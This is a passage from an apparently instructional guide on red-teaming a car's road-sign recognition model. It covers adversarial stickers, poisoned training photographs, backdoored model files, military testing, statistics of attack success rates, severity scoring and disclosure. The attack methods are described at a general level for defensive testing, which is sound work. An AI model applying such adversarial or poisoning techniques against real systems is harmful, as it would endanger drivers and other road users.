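Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to prioritise simple techniques, which the supplier can do without giving up calculated ones. The tester should begin with tape, paint, dirt and partly covered signs, which cost little and need no expertise. If a strip of tape makes the software report a speed limit, the supplier has an urgent problem. If only calculated stickers work, the danger depends on whether a skilled attacker wants to use them or somebody publishes the design. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers don't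 have to keep their changes too faint to see, so the tester should also try stickers that a driver would notice and ignore.

### SABER and tests under battlefield conditions

Armed forces are among the most likely targets of attackers who compute gradients. An enemy state can employ specialists and may capture a drone with the model still inside. It also has a strong reason to make a system miss a vehicle or mistake one kind of vehicle for another.

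DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to deal with this kind of opponent. It aims to build a red team with the tools and skills to assess AI-enabled military systems under operational conditions, because an attack that works on a laboratory model may fail against a moving vehicle with several sensors and a human operator. Field conditions can also help an attack succeed, for example if jamming one sensor leaves the system dependent on a camera that a printed pattern can fool.

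To settle the argument about gradients, SABER's red team would have to try simple and gradient-based attacks on the same systems, under the same conditions, and report how often each one changed a mission's outcome. Publishing those results would show an enemy which attacks work, so civilian testers may never see the most useful figures.

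## Scoring, reporting and judging the test

A carmaker deciding whether to install the sign reader may have only the red team's report to rely on. The carmaker needs enough detail to check each finding and, if necessary, to pay someone else to repeat the test.

### What a finding must contain

The entry below describes an invented result from the closed track.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Sign reader version 4.2 with the production camera; hash of the model file |
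| Rule for success | The software reports a speed limit for at least half a second in the last 40 metres |
| Access | Model file for designing the stickers; camera only during the trials |
| Attack settings | Design file, sticker sizes and positions, measured colours, software version, number of steps |
| Conditions | 30 mph, dry road, light readings, altered and clean signs in random order |
| Attempts and successes | Stickers: 2 misreadings in 30 approaches. Clean sign: none in 30 |
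| Cost | 60 hours of a specialist's time and $40 of materials |
| Effect on the whole system | The car still braked both times, because it had stored an earlier correct reading |

The tester should write down the rule for success before the first drive. If she chooses it afterwards, she can pick whichever rule gives the result she or the supplier wants. The entry also has to count every attempt, including those she considers spoiled, and give the reason for leaving any out of the score. Anyone repeating the work needs the design file, but a vandal would need it too, so the supplier can keep it in a restricted annex and publish only its hash.

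### What 30 attempts can show

The attack success rate describes only the test drives, but the carmaker wants to know the true rate over all similar drives. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

Suppose the stickers fail in all 30 approaches. If the true rate is *p* and the approaches are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

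(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The result is therefore compatible with an attack that works almost one time in ten. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here. To lower it to 1%, the tester would need about 300 attempts without a success.

If the attack succeeds twice, as in the table, the measured rate is 6.7%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 22%. This test could neither confirm nor refute a supplier's promise of a rate below 5%. Eight successes in 120 approaches would give the same measured rate with an interval of about 3% to 13%, so making four times as many approaches roughly halves the width of the interval.

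Both calculations apply only to attempts like the ones the tester made. An attacker who uses a better sticker or waits for low sun would have a different success rate.

### Why frames from one drive are not separate attempts

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 frames in a ten-second approach. They still count as one trial, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

A standard formula estimates how many independent attempts a set of frames is worth. For *m* frames from each drive, *N* frames in total and a correlation ρ between frames from the same drive, the effective number is

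*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 900 frames come from three drives and frames within a drive have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 3.3 independent frames. If none of the 900 contained a misreading, the upper limit for the true rate would be 0.3% with the frames treated as independent, but 63% with each drive treated as one attempt.

Separate drives can also be too similar. Thirty approaches in one sunny hour, all with the same print of the sticker, provide little evidence of what would happen in rain or with another print. The tester should drive on several days, use several prints, and report the results for each.

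### When two success rates can be compared

A carmaker may have reports on two sign readers, one with a success rate of 67% and the other with 20%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for such a comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. In their medical example, comparing the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the old one fails the first condition.

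Testers can easily make the same mistake. If an attack works on 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The two sign readers could therefore be equally weak but have different rates if one tester counted single attempts and the other counted the best of five. The rates would also differ if one test was targeted and the other untargeted.

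The second condition concerns the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues write mainly about chatbots, where the judge is often another language model that makes mistakes. For a sign reader, the judge may be a script that searches the log for "speed limit". If the script also counts a real speed limit sign further down the road, it inflates the success rate, and more drives won't correct the error. A person should check a sample of the script's decisions against the video.

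### Ranking findings by severity

A supplier with 20 findings has to decide which to repair first. For ordinary software flaws, companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that the US non-profit FIRST maintains. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), version 3.1 was still the most widely used, although version 4.0 had come out.

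In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer picks a category for each question, and each category has a fixed weight. For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, the base score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. The table applies FIRST's weights to a sticker finding and a poisoning finding. In both, the only direct damage is to integrity, meaning the system gives wrong answers.

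| | Stickers on a stop sign | Poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Physical, 0.20 | Network, 0.85 |
| Complexity | Low, 0.77 | High, 0.44 |
| Privileges needed | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Action by a user | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Exploitability (8.22 × the four weights) | 0.91 | 2.22 |
| Impact (6.42 × 0.56) | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Base score | 4.6 | 5.9 |

Both findings count as "medium". The scores depend on debatable choices, because the categories were made for computers. A vandal touches the sign but not the car, so another scorer might choose "local" instead of "physical" and get 6.2 for the stickers. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* lists such scoring differences between organisations as one of the system's weaknesses.

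The base score also doesn't include the attack success rate, so stickers that work in 2 of 30 approaches score the same as stickers that work every time. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) adds that a fixed score can't reflect changes in a model that keeps learning, and that CVSS doesn't measure susceptibility to poisoning or adversarial examples.

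The security company Rapid7 (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric for safety, but as CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* explains, supplemental metrics don't change the score. A carmaker can adjust the score for its own circumstances with the environmental metrics, but it has to assess these itself because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't.

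Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method designed for machine learning. The system's owner picks one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire, for example on how easily that attacker could alter the training data or the camera's surroundings. The program then scores each kind of attack in four steps:

1. Multiply the answers that bear on the attack's feasibility, put the product on a logarithmic scale, and rescale it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
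2. Estimate the success rate from published experiments on similar systems.
3. Work out the impact from the owner's answers about possible harm.
4. Multiply the three results by each other and by 10.

The program calculates likelihood separately for digital and physical attacks and then combines the two, but the examples below need only the physical version. The printed formula for impact gives a lower score to a more harmful attack, although the score should rise according to the accompanying text. The table therefore uses the severity itself, 0.9, as the impact. The feasibility answers are invented, and the rescaling assumes that the products for all attacks range from 0.001 to 1. The published success rates are close to those in the early sticker and BadNets experiments.

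| | Stickers on a stop sign | Poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility answers, multiplied | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Feasibility after rescaling | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Impact | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Published success rate | 85% | 90% |
| Risk score | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Success rate in the supplier's own test | 6.7% | 88% |
| Risk score with that rate | 0.5 | 5.3 |

The stickers rank first under published rates, but poisoning ranks first by a wide margin under the supplier's own results. Even the top of the stickers' confidence interval would raise their score only to 1.8. Published rates are a doubtful guide here because published sticker attacks mostly failed on recent production cars. A supplier that has paid for a test should use the measured rates.

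Shapira and colleagues tried their method on six working systems, none of which read road signs. Three specialists rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But they had already seen the program's rankings, which may have influenced their ratings, and nobody compared the rankings with later attacks. A language model had extracted the published success rates, and a manual check of 50 records gave it an average accuracy score of 0.8.

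Either score can help sort a long list. The report should print the inputs next to the score, so that a carmaker whose cars have no map or memory can calculate its own score.

### What a coloured matrix can show

Red teams often present their work as an ATLAS or ATT&CK matrix, colouring the cell for each technique they tried. The colours, like a count of techniques tested, don't show how thorough each test was, so a mostly green chart can be falsely reassuring. Three failed attempts with one sticker design could turn the Evade AI Model cell green, even though an attack that works more often than not could also fail three times in a row.

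The percentage of techniques tested is no better. The exercise planned for the sign reader uses nine of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 release of ATLAS, or about 9%. The supplier could raise that figure by paying for tests of chatbot techniques irrelevant to its product.

The chart is useful as a map of the work. Each cell can have one of five labels:

- ruled out, with the reason;
- relevant but not tested;
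- tested without success, with the number of attempts;
- successful and noticed by the defenders;
- successful and unnoticed.

The carmaker can then see the gaps, and next year's tester will know where to start. Like the test plan, the chart should name the catalogue release.

### Testing the fix

Suppose the first stickers worked in 12 of 30 approaches (40%). The supplier adds photographs of stickered signs to its training data, and the same stickers then work in 5 of 30 (17%). Even if the fix had done nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 8% of such comparisons, so the retest needs more approaches, under the same conditions and with the same rule for success.

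Even a fall to 0 in 30 would show only that the fix resists the old stickers. The model may have learned to ignore black and white bars in two places. The tester should therefore calculate new stickers against the repaired model, as in any adaptive attack, and try other colours and positions. If the new design works in 11 of 30 approaches, the supplier has blocked one pattern but left the weakness in place. The tester also has to repeat the test with clean signs, in case the repaired software now misses real speed limits.

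A calculation based on published results can't replace this work. Shapira and colleagues update a risk score after a fix by multiplying it by the attack success rate that published studies report for protected models. In their example, a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give a new score of 1.8. But the original score already includes the success rate before the fix. If the attack used to work 60% of the time and now works 30%, the risk has halved, so the new score should be 3.0. Their formula makes the fix look better than it is unless the attack originally worked every time.

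### Whom to tell

The tester reports first to the supplier that hired her. Other companies have probably built products on the same ready-made image model, so if she finds a backdoor in it, the model's publisher also has to know. Only the publisher can replace the file and warn its customers. The contract should let the tester or the supplier pass on such findings.

Security researchers usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the affected companies agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. When many companies are involved, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them.

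Adversarial examples are harder to handle because a sticker design may transfer to models from companies the tester has never heard of. She can list the models she tried, with the results for each, and privately offer the test to other makers of sign readers. She should include the number of attempts, because a company that tries the stickers once and gets a correct reading might otherwise conclude that its product is safe. If there is still no fix when the agreed delay ends, she can publish the kind of weakness and the precautions against it without the printable design.

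### Identifiers and incident records

Publicly known software flaws usually get an identifier from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether their version has it. It is unclear how well these identifiers suit flaws in a model's learned behaviour. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from its AI working group's survey on AI-related flaws.

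NVIDIA argues that giving an identifier to an individual model is usually a mistake. It says that under the rules a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that the real flaws are in the software that loads and runs the model. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in the question. According to CVE Board minutes, the working group also thought that most issues arise in applications of models, and it drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers.

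The argument is convincing for stickers on road signs, because every sign-reading model makes some mistakes and no particular version introduced the weakness. It is less convincing for a backdoored model file, because that file has a version and a hash, somebody can replace it, and a buyer would benefit from looking it up.

For a general weakness, the tester can cite the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of flaw. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, reports that MITRE has marked CWE-1039 as AI-related. This entry covers recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly, which fits the sign reader's problem well.

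Other channels collect AI flaws and incidents. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed several of them.

| Channel | What it collects | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Flaws in AI systems, including bias and poor performance | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site; doesn't cover systems in operation |
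| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near-harms, often from several reports each | 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but contributors often leave technical fields blank |
| ATLAS | Techniques, with case studies of incidents and exercises | Entries may lack attempts and success rates |

A track test that harmed nobody doesn't belong in the AI Incident Database, but it could become an ATLAS case study. MITRE has also run a scheme called AI Incident Sharing since 2024. Organisations submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE passes anonymised information to other participants. This may encourage companies to report attacks they would otherwise hide, although outsiders can't check the records.

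### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and co-authors, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper compares published exercises and finds that they differed in purpose, in what the testers attacked, in the people and resources involved, and in how people used the results. A company could therefore run almost any exercise, call it red teaming and publish a favourable summary.

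They didn't conclude that red teaming is useless, and some later critics have been harsher about safety tests in general. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies that a test result supports some claims and not others, and that a tester can calculate which before she starts. Suppose the carmaker wants to distinguish a sign reader that the stickers fool on 10% of approaches from one that they fool on 5%. The ratio between the chances of 30 failures in a row is

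(0.90 / 0.95)³⁰ ≈ 0.20

A clean result therefore cuts the odds that the sign reader is the worse one, rather than the better one, to a fifth of what they were before the test. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds fall only to 0.86 of their earlier value, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests for AI models and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

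One reproduced failure is enough to show that the system can fail in this way, but a test that finds no failures can't rule that out, however large it is.

Kaur also shows why a high attack success rate doesn't make a good test. Suppose an attack fools 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. One failure then divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If the attack instead fools 85% of strong systems, one failure reduces those odds by only a third. The tester can estimate these rates by trying her attack on a sign reader she knows to be weak and on another that has had adversarial training.

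The calculations assume that test attempts are independent and similar to the attacks the system will face, but attackers have every reason to violate those assumptions. The calculations still make it harder to run a test just for show, because a supplier that states its sample size and rule for success in advance can't adjust them to fit the result. Kaur points to medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require that trials be registered in advance and large enough to detect harm.

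AI testing has no equivalent yet. OWASP's guidance sets out the order of the work, and Chouldechova and colleagues set conditions for comparing results, but a company can ignore both. Legal duties such as those in the EU AI Act don't specify how robust a system must be.

### Questions for someone handed a report

- Which version did the team test, and is it the one on sale?
- What harm was the team trying to cause, and did it fix the rule for success in advance?
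- What access did the team have for each result?
- How many independent attempts did it make, and what is the confidence interval?
- Did the same attack work on a system known to be weak?
- Did anyone adapt the attack to the product's defences, and again after the fix?
- What happened to the whole car, and not just to the model?
- Which relevant attacks did nobody try, and why?
- Who paid for the test, and could they remove findings from the report?
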